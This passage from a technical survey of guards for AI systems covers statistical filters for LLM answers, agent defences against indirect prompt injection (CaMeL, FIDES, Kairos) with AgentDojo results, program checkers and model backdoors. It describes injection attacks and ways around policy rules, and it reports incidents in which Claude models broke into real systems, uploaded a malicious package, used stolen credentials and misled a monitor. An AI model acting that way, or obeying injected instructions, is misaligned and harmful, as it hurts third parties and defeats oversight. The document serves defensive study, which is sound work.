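Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) got strong results on competition mathematics with a related test in *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks*. They fixed 23 rules for releasing answers before looking at the calibration labels. Most rules had a model solve the problem again from scratch and compared its new answer with the original. For example, a rule might release an answer once three new attempts agreed with it and withhold it once three disagreed. Of the rules that passed a statistical test on the calibration data,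 the guard picked the one that released the most answers.

Five fine-tuned models produced 2,326 answers, of which 4.26% were wrong. With a target error rate of 1.5%, the guard released 76.1% of answers on average, and the error rate on new answers stayed below the target in all 15 splits of the data. A person could handle the remaining answers.

The choice of score mattered a great deal. A single new attempt by the larger of the two solvers matched 80% of correct answers and 9% of wrong ones. When Lee and colleagues instead prompted the original model to judge whether its answer was correct, it marked 72.5% of the correct answers and 54.5% of the wrong ones as correct. No rule based on this second score passed the test at any target.

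Guaranteeing a very low error rate requires a lot of labelled data. The 23 rules shared a 5% allowance for false approval, so even a rule with no errors needed about 406 released calibration answers to pass at the 1.5% error target and more than 1,200 at the 0.5% target. At 0.5%, the guard found an acceptable rule in only 5 of the 15 splits.

The test also assumes that the answers are independent, but the five models attempted the same 500 problems. When Lee and colleagues counted each problem only once, the error bounds widened. The measured error rates are therefore more convincing than the formal confidence level.

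### Removing claims instead of whole answers

A long answer often contains a few false claims among many true ones, so withholding the whole answer would discard the true ones too. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a guard that splits an answer into separate claims, scores each one, removes those below a threshold and joins the rest into a shorter answer. Their guarantee, which they call *conformal factuality*, is that with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every remaining claim is supported by the reference material.

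The threshold rule is the same as before, with a loss of 1 if any false claim remains. Removing more claims can never add a false one, so the proof still holds. With 199 calibration answers and a 95% target, the threshold may leave a false claim in at most 9 of those answers.

Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 write the answers, split them into claims, and merge the claims that remained after filtering. The best practical score for a claim came from generating five more answers to the same question and counting how many contained it. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, the filter removed his date and place of birth and a claim about award nominations, but kept the outline of his career.

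They labelled answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets by hand. For biographies, the share of answers with no false claim rose from about 25% to about 80%, and the filter removed around half of the claims. For real search queries from the Natural Questions dataset, the share rose by about 15 percentage points and the filter removed a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, where the claims are steps in a solution, the gain was similar and the filter removed only about 10%.

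Later experiments with stricter targets have lost much more. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) applied the method to a system in which GPT-6 Luna searches Wikipedia, decides whether to search again, and then writes an answer. The experiments used 60 questions from each dataset and averaged the results over 100 splits into 30 calibration and 30 test questions.

| Dataset and target | Responses with any claim left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among non-empty responses |
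|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, no filter | 100% | 100% | 65.3% |
| Natural Questions, 80% | 79.3% | 63.0% | 78.1% |
| Natural Questions, 90% | 51.4% | 36.0% | 84.5% |
| Natural Questions, 95% | 17.2% | 10.7% | 89.1% |
| TriviaQA, no filter | 100% | 100% | 85.3% |
| TriviaQA, 80% | 98.5% | 98.2% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA, 90% | 74.4% | 69.7% | 89.4% |
| TriviaQA, 95% | 51.2% | 43.2% | 95.6% |

The guarantee counts an empty response as correct. At the 95% target on Natural Questions, about 98% of responses met the standard, but 83% of all responses were empty. Only 89% of the non-empty responses were fully supported. That is better than the original 65%, but a "95% factual" label would still mislead users.

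The small calibration set made the losses worse. With 30 calibration answers, a 95% target allows no exceptions, so the highest-scoring false claim among them sets the threshold for every answer. A larger set would allow a few exceptions. But the same researchers had found similar losses with older models in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026), where a 95% target left between 4% and 31% of the claims.

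Better scores can recover much of the lost content. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) combines three language models' judgments of each claim. Its method, MACI, sorts the claims from most to least likely to be true and adds them one by one while the product of their probabilities stays above a threshold. If the probabilities are 0.99, 0.97, 0.9 and 0.6, the running products are 0.99, 0.96, 0.86 and 0.52, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps three claims.

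On a set of long medical answers, Noh and colleagues compared MACI with the original method:

| Target | Claims kept, original method | Claims kept, MACI |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 30% |

Both methods met the targets on average. Even so, at 95% the better one deleted 70% of the text's claims.

The filter can only delete, so it can't add important information that an answer lacks. Deletions can also make an answer misleading. If the filter removes a true but low-scoring warning from a medical answer, the advice may become more dangerous even though every remaining sentence is correct. This is not an error under the guarantee.

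The filter also inherits any mistakes in the calibration set's labels. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels. In Rehman and Yeh's experiments, the model that wrote the claims also judged whether they were supported. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit in which only 45% to 51% of the claims that an automatic judge had flagged as false were real fabrications. A judge that is too harsh makes the filter delete too much, but one that is too lenient is worse, because the filter lets more errors through while appearing to meet its target.

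Scores based on agreement have a similar weakness. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model may confidently repeat a widespread misconception in every sample. If the calibration set includes such cases and labels them correctly, the threshold accounts for them but still can't identify the misconception in a new answer.

### An average over questions

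The guarantee is an average over questions, so the error rate can be much higher for some kinds of question than for others. Suppose 90% of questions are easy and 10% are hard. If the guard releases a wrong answer to 1% of the easy questions and 41% of the hard ones, its overall error rate is 5%, but a user who asks only hard questions gets wrong answers 41% of the time.

Noh and colleagues measured a milder version of this. They grouped the medical answers by how likely each was to contain false claims. With a single threshold and a target of 80%, the low-risk group reached 84% but the high-risk group reached only 73%.

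The usual solution is to set a separate threshold for each group. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) developed an early version for language models, in which the threshold varies with features of the question and answer. MACI calibrates each group's threshold on that group's past cases, and its high-risk group reached 80% in the same test.

Each group then needs its own labelled data. For a 5% error target, that means at least 19 labelled answers per group before the guard can release anything, and usually many more before it releases much. Someone also has to define the groups in advance, and a high error rate on a type of question spread across several groups remains hidden. Making the groups smaller doesn't lead to a guarantee for each individual answer, which Noh and colleagues note is impossible without further assumptions about the data.

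The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, but an operator has only one, which may be a lucky or an unlucky draw. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers in half, the share of fully correct responses varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Some of this variation came from the small test halves, and a larger calibration set would reduce the rest. The confidence-based tests described above address this problem directly, which is a good reason to prefer them when errors are serious.

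### When the questions change

The guard with a 1% error rate on easy questions and 41% on hard ones has an overall error rate of 5% when hard questions make up 10% of the traffic. If their share grows to 50%, the overall error rate rises to 21%, although neither the model nor the threshold has changed. The calibration set is then no longer a fair sample of the new questions, so the data are not exchangeable and the proof doesn't apply.

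In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of failure. They calibrated filters on claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to text from smaller open models. The share of fully correct responses could then fall below the target, especially at strict targets and on mathematics problems. In another test, they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and factuality fell sharply as the proportion of false claims rose.

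Adding similar false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but only if the calibration set contained roughly as many of them as the test data, or more. Adding them also left many more responses empty, because the scores couldn't separate the planted claims from the true ones. An operator would have to guess the future rate of such claims, losing the guarantee if the guess was too low and emptying more responses than necessary if it was too high.

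If the operator knows how the questions have changed, weighting the calibration questions to match the new traffic can help. In the example, each hard question would count 5 times and each easy one about 0.56 times. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates such weights from how similar the prompts are. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, this method came closer to its target after a shift than the standard method did.

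Weighting works only if the calibration set contains some questions of the new kind and the model is as likely as before to answer each kind correctly. A model update can suddenly break the second condition. The weights are also estimates. Noh and colleagues calibrated MACI on easier medical answers and tested it on harder ones, with a target of 80%. The three risk groups reached 68%, 65% and 77%. After reweighting, they reached 76%, 84% and 75%, which is better overall but still below the target in two groups.

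Another defence is to set a separate threshold for each group of questions. If the error rate is at most 5% in every group, the overall rate stays at most 5% however the mix of groups changes, as long as the questions within each group remain similar. This requires identifying which group each question belongs to. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) uses a classifier to estimate the group, and its guarantee requires the classifier's probabilities to be accurate across many overlapping subsets of the data.

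A guard can do without exchangeability altogether if it learns promptly whether each released answer was wrong. After every question, it changes the threshold by

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\gamma\,(e_t-\alpha),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if it released a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets the size of the adjustment. Errors make the guard stricter, and everything else slowly makes it more permissive. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a threshold above 1 blocks everything, so the threshold can never rise much further. This limits the total number of errors. With $\gamma=0.05$ and a 5% target, the guard releases at most 520 wrong answers in any sequence of 10,000 questions, even if an attacker chooses them.

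The condition is hard to meet, because nobody finds out about errors in free text straight away. The bound also allows errors to cluster. An attacker who knows how to get confident wrong answers could cause about 20 in a row before the guard shut down and refused honest users as well. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies abstention when feedback is partial and may come from an adversary.

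If a filter's threshold is fixed, an attacker can search for questions the filter gets wrong and ask the same one a thousand times. A 5% error rate on ordinary questions doesn't limit how often this attack succeeds. Better scores make the search harder, but Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved under cryptographic assumptions that filters much weaker than the model can't catch all harmful content in general.

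## Language model agents: limits on actions that the model cannot change

A language model *agent* can act as well as answer questions. The software around the model gives it *tools*, which are functions for reading email, searching the web, moving files or making payments. The model chooses a tool, the software runs it and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses again until it has finished the task.

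Some of the text that an agent reads, such as web pages and emails, comes from strangers. The model receives this text and the user's instructions as one stream and doesn't reliably tell them apart, so it may follow a stranger's instructions while using the user's permissions. Security researchers call this *indirect prompt injection*. A filter with a statistical guarantee is little help against someone who can keep rewriting the text until it passes.

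The alternative is to assume that some text will fool the model and to restrict what a fooled model can do. Ordinary software outside the model enforces the restriction, as in run-time assurance for aircraft.

### CaMeL: a plan that outside text cannot change

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented one such design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its three parts:

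- A planning model sees only the user's request and trusted information such as descriptions of the tools. It writes a short Python program to carry out the request.
- A second, "quarantined" model reads outside text when the program needs a summary or a detail from it. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps a record for each value and checks a policy before every tool call.

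According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which describes an add-on for checking plans before they run, the record lists the value's *sources* and its permitted *readers*.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to summarise the notes from Tuesday's meeting and email the summary to Priya.

1. The planning model writes a program with three steps: fetch the notes, have the quarantined model summarise them, and send the summary to Priya.
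2. The interpreter fetches the notes and records that they come from a shared document that Ana, Priya and Tom may read.
3. The quarantined model writes the summary, which inherits the notes' sources and readers.
4. The interpreter checks the policy, which in this example allows an email only if the recipient may read everything in it. Priya may read the notes, so the interpreter sends the email.

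Now suppose someone has added a line to the notes telling the agent to send Ana's bank statements to an outside address. The planning model never receives this line. The quarantined model does, but it can only return text. No step in the program opens the bank statements, and the only email goes to Priya.

A fixed plan isn't always enough. If Ana asks the agent to email the summary to whoever chaired the meeting, the address has to come from the notes, and anyone who can edit the notes could insert their own address. The program would then run as planned and send the summary to a stranger. The policy prevents this because the stranger isn't a permitted reader.

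### What the guarantee covers

Peters-Gill and colleagues define the guarantee in two parts. The first is *control-flow integrity*, which means that only the user's request and other trusted information determine the program. Outside text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't add a step. The second part is that the interpreter enforces the policy on every tool call.

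The guarantee covers an adversary who controls text that the tools fetch and can word it in any way. It doesn't cover an adversary who can change the user's request, the tool descriptions, the interpreter or the policy. It also doesn't cover mistakes by the planning model. If that model misunderstands Ana and writes a program that deletes the wrong folder, only the policy can stop the deletion.

Outside text can still corrupt an answer. An email might lead the quarantined model to write a false or empty summary, which the interpreter would deliver. Outside text can also determine which branch of the program runs. If the program pays an invoice only when it is overdue, whoever writes the invoice decides whether it is paid, unless the policy blocks the payment.

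Information can leak without appearing in any message. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a program that reads a secret number and contacts a website that many times. Anyone who can see the website's log can learn the number by counting the requests, although no request contains it.

The interpreter can have gaps too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) showed that, in a formal model of such systems, changing untrusted data can't affect any value that tests as trusted. But Peters-Gill and colleagues report that the same researchers found cases in which CaMeL's actual interpreter misses a dependency. Suppose a program sets "urgent" to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email asks for a quick reply. If the email doesn't ask for one, "urgent" stays "no" and may still count as trusted, although the email determined its value.

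### A policy that checks the wrong thing

The interpreter enforces whatever policy it has, including a bad one. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) tested a small agent, not based on CaMeL, that sometimes had to upload a status report. The agent ran in a *sandbox* (an isolated environment) with no network access. In some configurations, a program outside the sandbox sent the agent's requests to approved services.

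With the sandbox alone, no attack caused harm in the first set of tests, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs because the uploads failed. Adding the outside program restored the uploads, but the program also delivered planted secrets to the approved service, because the rule checked where a request was going but not what it contained.

Singh and Srinivasa then blocked any request that contained a complete line from a sensitive file. This rule allowed all the harmless uploads, but two attacks in a larger set succeeded by sending only part of a line. In another test, they allowed only one exact text to be sent. This stopped both attack runs but also rejected both harmless reports because their formatting differed slightly. Ignoring formatting differences let the harmless reports through and still stopped the attacks, though this test had only four runs. All the tests used a single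 model, so they show how a policy can fail but not how often.

### Results on AgentDojo

Most tests of these guards use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: office work, Slack, banking and travel. To test security, researchers plant instructions in text that the agent will read during a task and count how often it carries them out.

CaMeL completes 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without a guard, according to Singh and Srinivasa's account of the original paper. (Tallam and Miller quote 67%, apparently from an earlier version.)

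Other teams have reproduced CaMeL's security but not its task completion rate. In *Kairos*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL with its policies enforced and GPT-4.1 as the model. The attack success rate fell from 47.0% to 0.2%, but the completion rate for ordinary tasks also fell, from 82.7% to 38.0%. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, and it completed 29 of the 97 tasks.

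These runs differ in several ways, including how the researchers connected CaMeL to the benchmark, so it's hard to say what caused the gap. One likely factor is that Hempel and colleagues had nobody to approve actions that the policy blocked. An operator can probably expect the 77% only after careful work on the tool descriptions and policies.

Most of the lost tasks that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined failed because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. If Ana asks the agent to do everything on her to-do list, the planning model can't write the steps without reading the list. An ordinary agent would read it and then decide what to do. The planning model also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so the researchers had to add this to the tool descriptions. Sometimes a tool returned data for a slightly different period from the one requested,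 and the program continued anyway.

Some requests conflict with the guard's purpose. In many AgentDojo banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A guard that stops the agent from following instructions in documents has to refuse these requests, even though the user wants the instructions followed.

### Microsoft's FIDES: planning one step at a time

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible design developed at Microsoft that lets the model plan one step at a time. FIDES labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. Data derived from two documents can go only to people who may read both.

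When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it under a name and shows the planning model only the name. The planning model can pass the named text to another tool or have an isolated model process it. It can also read the text, but its later decisions then count as untrusted, and the policy blocks consequential actions such as payments.

The design also allows an intermediate option. Suppose Ana asks the agent to check her last three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add the meeting to her calendar. The isolated model reads the emails and may return only "yes" or "no". Neither word can carry a stranger's instructions, so the policy can let the planning model see the answer and continue. If the answer is "yes", the isolated model extracts the date and time, which go into the calendar without the planning model reading them. A stranger could still put a false meeting in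 Ana's calendar, but couldn't make the agent do anything else.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, but without this yes-or-no option. The table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks completed and the number of successful attacks, excluding cases that the benchmark misjudged.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
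| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without policies | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

The policies stopped all the attacks, even for the ordinary agent. Hiding untrusted text let the agent complete some tasks that the policies would otherwise have blocked. A stronger model, o1, raised the travel score from 41% to 68%, mainly because it was better at working with text it couldn't see.

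The zeros depend on how the data was labelled. Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the test couldn't include an attack through data wrongly labelled as trusted. The test shows that the enforcement worked, but a company labelling its own data won't know which types of data future attacks will use.

The choice of policy also affects how many tasks the agent completes. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares the FIDES policy with one based on where data came from, using the same enforcement software. Attacks succeeded 0.6% of the time under the FIDES policy and 0.9% under the other. The agent completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the FIDES policy and 62.5% under the other, compared with 83.7% when the software enforced neither.

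### Waiting before deciding

A guard that must allow or block each action immediately often has too little evidence. For example, a coding agent might install a small script that a setup guide recommends. Blocking every such script would prevent a lot of legitimate work, but a harmful one may look normal until it runs.

Hempel and colleagues' guard, Kairos, can postpone the decision on whether to allow an action. It runs the agent in an isolated virtual machine and intercepts everything that would leave the machine. Kairos uses a policy to release or refuse the clear cases. It holds the doubtful ones, applying file changes to a temporary copy so that the agent can usually keep working. Before anything becomes irreversible, a separate language model or a person reviews what has happened and decides whether to allow the held actions.

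With GPT-4.1 as the agent, Kairos completed 85.1% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, about the same as without a guard. Only 2.7% of attacks succeeded. A version that refused every doubtful action completed only 42.7% of the tasks, with no measurable improvement in security.

Kairos guarantees that nothing leaves the virtual machine until the guard releases it, even if the agent is actively hostile. This guarantee holds only if the virtual machine and the guard work correctly and there is no unmonitored route to the outside. Kairos does not guarantee that the guard releases only the right actions, because the reviewing model also reads untrusted text and an attacker may persuade it. When an attacker repeatedly rewrote the planted text in response to failures, 8.8% of attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% without a guard. The attacks that succeeded despite the guard were in tasks where the user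 had asked the agent to follow a document.

AgentDojo's tools are simulated, so these tests used an adapter instead of the virtual machine. They therefore measure the quality of the decisions but not the strength of the isolation.

### Longer tasks and teams of agents

AgentDojo's tasks are short, and its results may not carry over to open-ended work. *AgentDyn* (2026) presents a benchmark of tasks in which the agent has to keep planning as it learns more. One guard tested on it, Progent, checks tool calls against a policy that a language model derives from the user's request. In the GPT-4o results that Hempel and colleagues quote from *AgentDyn*, Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 37.8% to 1.7%, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 53.3% to 6.7%. Repeating the user's request after the outside text didn't reduce task completion, but 31.2% of attacks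 still succeeded. Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own comparison on AgentDyn because CaMeL fixes its program before the task begins.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder still to guard. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to such agents by having the planning model prepare for many possible screens in advance. The average plan had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. Of 109 tasks that an unguarded agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the guarded version solved 28% on the first attempt and 57% in at least one of five attempts. The 57% figure is less useful for tasks such as payments, where a failed attempt may already have done harm.

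Policies are also hard to write for these agents, because a click at the same coordinates could delete a file or just close a window. A misleading image on the screen can therefore steer the agent into a harmful branch of its own plan. Foerster and colleagues tried two extra checks to prevent this, but attacks got past both.

Protecting each agent separately isn't enough when several work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent fetched data, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. Each used CaMeL. The coordinating agent included a summary of the fetched data in its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted, so instructions hidden in the data could change the messaging agent's plan.

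The paper's method sends instructions and data separately, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In tests on a version of AgentDojo for teams, with five models and 949 attack cases for each, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without a guard, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the paper's method. On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The paper's method lowered completion by another 3.2 points on average.

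### When the limit is missing

A limit protects only if it is in place. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Each test asked the model to find a hidden piece of information on a target machine. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet connection open.

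In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described the environment as simulated, despite clear evidence that it was real. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with stronger hints that the environment was real, the model still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

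Anthropic considers this behaviour misaligned, but believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. Unlike a sentence in a prompt, a missing network connection limits the model's actions no matter how the model interprets its situation.

The mistake also went unnoticed for months. Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and identified the fourth, from January, only in August. One type of monitor Anthropic later tested would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Before each run, an operator could detect an open connection more directly with a simple program that tries to reach the internet from inside the test environment.

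Isolation can fail in other ways. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, where the limit existed but wasn't strong enough. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions online. Checking the configuration wouldn't have prevented this, because the access was intentional. The testers would have needed a narrower limit on what the model could do online.

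## Answers that can be checked: proofs, programs and self-correction

Restricting what an agent can do doesn't show whether its work is correct. For some tasks, a program can check the answer quickly even if it was very hard to produce. Finding the prime factors of a large number may take a computer years, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying them together.

A guard can require a trusted checker to confirm each answer before accepting it. Unlike the statistical filters for language models, this guard needs no sample of past cases, and it works even if an attacker chooses the questions and controls the black box. A bad black box can waste time or fail to produce an acceptable answer, but it can't get a wrong answer accepted.

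### Checking a matrix product

In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check the product of two matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose the black box receives two tables, $A$ and $B$, each with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, and returns a table $C$ that should equal $AB$. The checker does the following:

1. It draws a list $r$ of $n$ random zeros and ones.
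2. It computes $Br$, then $A(Br)$, and separately $Cr$.
3. It rejects $C$ if $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ differ.

A correct $C$ always passes. The checker only multiplies tables by lists, and each product takes about $n^2$ multiplications. With $n=1{,}000$, one round takes about 3 million multiplications, while computing $AB$ by the schoolbook method takes a billion.

For example, let

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},$$

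and suppose the black box returns 51 instead of 50 in the last position. With $r=(1,1)$, the checker gets $A(Br)=(41,93)$ and $Cr=(41,94)$, so it rejects the answer. With $r=(1,0)$, both results are $(19,43)$ and the error gets through. Of the four possible lists, the two that end in 1 expose the error.

If $C$ is not equal to $AB$, at least half of the possible lists $r$ of 0s and 1s reveal the error. In that case, $D=AB-C$ has a nonzero entry $d$ in some row $i$ and column $j$. The $i$-th entry of $Dr$ is $d\,r_j$ plus a sum that doesn't involve $r_j$. With the rest of $r$ fixed, this entry can be zero for at most one of the two values of $r_j$, so $ABr$ and $Cr$ differ for at least one of them. Each round uses a new random list, so a wrong answer passes 20 rounds with probability at most $1/2^{20}$, or 1 in 1,048,576.

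The checker has to draw the lists after it receives $C$, because a black box with access to them in advance could construct a wrong table that passes. If the black box can submit a million wrong tables, one of them might well pass 20 rounds. With 40 rounds, the chance that any of them passes is again below one in a million.

For very large matrices, Freivalds' test checks a product faster than any method can compute it. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how OpenAI's AI proved in November 2026 that the best possible exponent for matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Until then, nobody knew if checking a product was fundamentally easier than computing it, and many computer scientists expected that someone would eventually find a way to multiply matrices in little more than $n^2$ steps.

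### Program checkers

Blum and Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, turned this idea into a general theory. Their *program checker* tests a program's answer to one particular question, and it may ask the program other questions along the way. It has to meet two conditions, each with high probability. If the program is correct on every input, the checker accepts the answer. If the answer to this question is wrong, the checker reports a fault. (If this answer is right but the program is wrong elsewhere, the checker may do either.)

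Testing a program on examples doesn't guarantee that it will be right on the next input, and proving that a black-box program is correct on every input is often impossible. A checker avoids both problems because it only needs to verify that the current answer is right.

One example is a program that decides whether two networks are the same apart from the labels on their points. If the program outputs yes, the checker runs it again on marked copies of the networks to find out which point corresponds to which. It marks a point in the first network, tries marking each point in the second, and runs the program each time to see whether the marked networks still match. Once it has paired all the points, it compares the lines between them in the two networks.

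The way to check a "no" is less obvious, since there is no pairing to inspect. The checker secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two networks, shuffles its labels, and runs the program to test whether the shuffled network matches the first one. If the networks are different, a correct program always gives the answer that fits the coin. If they are the same, the shuffled network carries no information about the coin, so the program's answer fits the coin only half the time. The chance that a wrong "no" survives 20 rounds is below one in a million.

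### Limiting the wasted time

A checker alone doesn't stop the black box from running forever or producing one wrong answer after another. As with database queries, the guard can set a time limit and switch to a classical solver when the time runs out, if one exists for the problem.

Suppose the classical solver takes 10 minutes and a check takes one second. The black box finds a correct answer in 5 seconds on 95% of problems. On the rest, the guard stops it after 60 seconds and runs the classical solver. The average time is about 39 seconds, and the worst case is 11 minutes and 1 second, which includes the time limit, a last check and the classical solver. If the black box never works, the user loses 61 seconds per problem.

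Often nobody knows in advance how long the classical solver will take, so it's hard to choose a sensible limit. The guard can instead run both methods at once on the same processor. If it gives the black box a share $s$ of the processor's time, the total is at most

$$\min\left\{\frac{T_{\text{black box}}}{s},\;\frac{T_{\text{classical}}}{1-s}\right\},$$

where $T_{\text{black box}}$ includes checking. With $s=0.9$, the guarded system takes at most 1.11 times as long as the black box and at most 10 times as long as the classical solver. This is the usual trade-off between consistency and robustness, but it now affects only the time, because the checker guarantees the answer whatever the share.

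### Self-correction

A checker can detect a wrong answer but can't repair it. In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld showed that for some functions, a program that is right on most inputs can be made right on every input by running it on other inputs.

The simplest case is a linear function, for which $f(x+y)=f(x)+f(y)$. To find $f(x)$, the guard draws a random input $r$, queries the black box at $x+r$ and at $r$, and subtracts the second answer from the first.

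Take the function $f(x)=7x$ on the numbers 0 to 100, with arithmetic that wraps round after 100, as on a clock with 101 hours. The correct value at 40 is 280, which wraps round to 78. Suppose the black box is right everywhere except at 40, where it always answers 0, so repeating the question doesn't help. If the guard draws $r=15$, it asks about $40+15=55$ and 15, gets the correct values 82 and 4, and subtracts to get 78. The method fails only when one of the two questions is about 40, which happens for $r=0$ and $r=40$, or 2 draws out of 101.

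Suppose the black box errs on 1% of inputs. For any $x$, the inputs $r$ and $x+r$ are each uniformly random, so each answer is wrong with probability 1% and the estimate is wrong with probability at most 2%. This holds even when the black box's own answer for $x$ is always wrong.

The guard can repeat this with fresh random inputs and take a majority vote. With three estimates, the chance of a wrong result is at most about 1 in 800, and with nine it is below 1 in 2 million. If the black box errs on at least a quarter of inputs, each estimate may be wrong half the time, and the vote no longer helps.

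The method needs a function whose value at any input can be worked out from its values at random inputs, a property called *random self-reducibility*. Polynomials have it too. For a polynomial of degree 3, and arithmetic that wraps round at a prime number larger than 4,

$$f(x)=4f(x+r)-6f(x+2r)+4f(x+3r)-f(x+4r),$$

so the guard asks four questions, and an error rate of 1% becomes at most 4%. Matrix multiplication also works with four questions. The guard adds random tables $R$ and $S$ to $A$ and $B$ and uses

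$$AB=(A+R)(B+S)-(A+R)S-R(B+S)+RS.$$

Here it doesn't even need a vote, since it can run Freivalds' test on each estimate and keep the first that passes.

The black box must also answer each question independently of the others. If it remembers earlier questions, it can subtract $r$ from $x+r$ to recover $x$ and choose its errors based on $x$.

The error rate has to be low on uniformly random inputs. This is a serious restriction for learned systems, because a model that is 99% accurate on the inputs people usually give it may be wrong on most random ones. The guard can test for this by drawing random pairs $x$ and $y$ and counting how often the black box's value at $x+y$ differs from the sum of its values at $x$ and $y$. If they rarely differ, the black box agrees with *some* linear function on most inputs. In the clock example, checking that the corrected value at 1 is 7 then confirms that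 it is the right function.

### Models with hidden backdoors

Self-correction is attractive when someone may have tampered with a model, because inspecting the model is not a reliable defence. A *backdoor* is a hidden fault that makes a model misbehave on inputs an attacker has prepared. In 2022, Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect.

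*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a guard with only black-box access to a model can sometimes remove a backdoor without finding it. The attacker's input $x$ never reaches the model, which receives only scrambled inputs such as $x+r$ and $r$, for a random $r$. These are unlikely to set off the backdoor if the model is accurate on most random inputs.

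One defence removes backdoors from the model as a whole. Another corrects the answer for one input at a time, which takes less computation. Both depend on the *true* answers having a suitable structure, such as being close to a linear function or a polynomial. An attacker who chooses the model still can't change this structure.

The method's reliance on this structure is also its main limitation. Adding random numbers to an X-ray produces noise, and no known formula recovers the right diagnosis of the original image from a model's diagnoses of noise. The method therefore suits numerical tasks much better than medical images or text.

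An attacker who can only add bad examples to someone else's training data has less control than one who trains the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted by poisoning training data are not cryptographic.

### Proof assistants as guards

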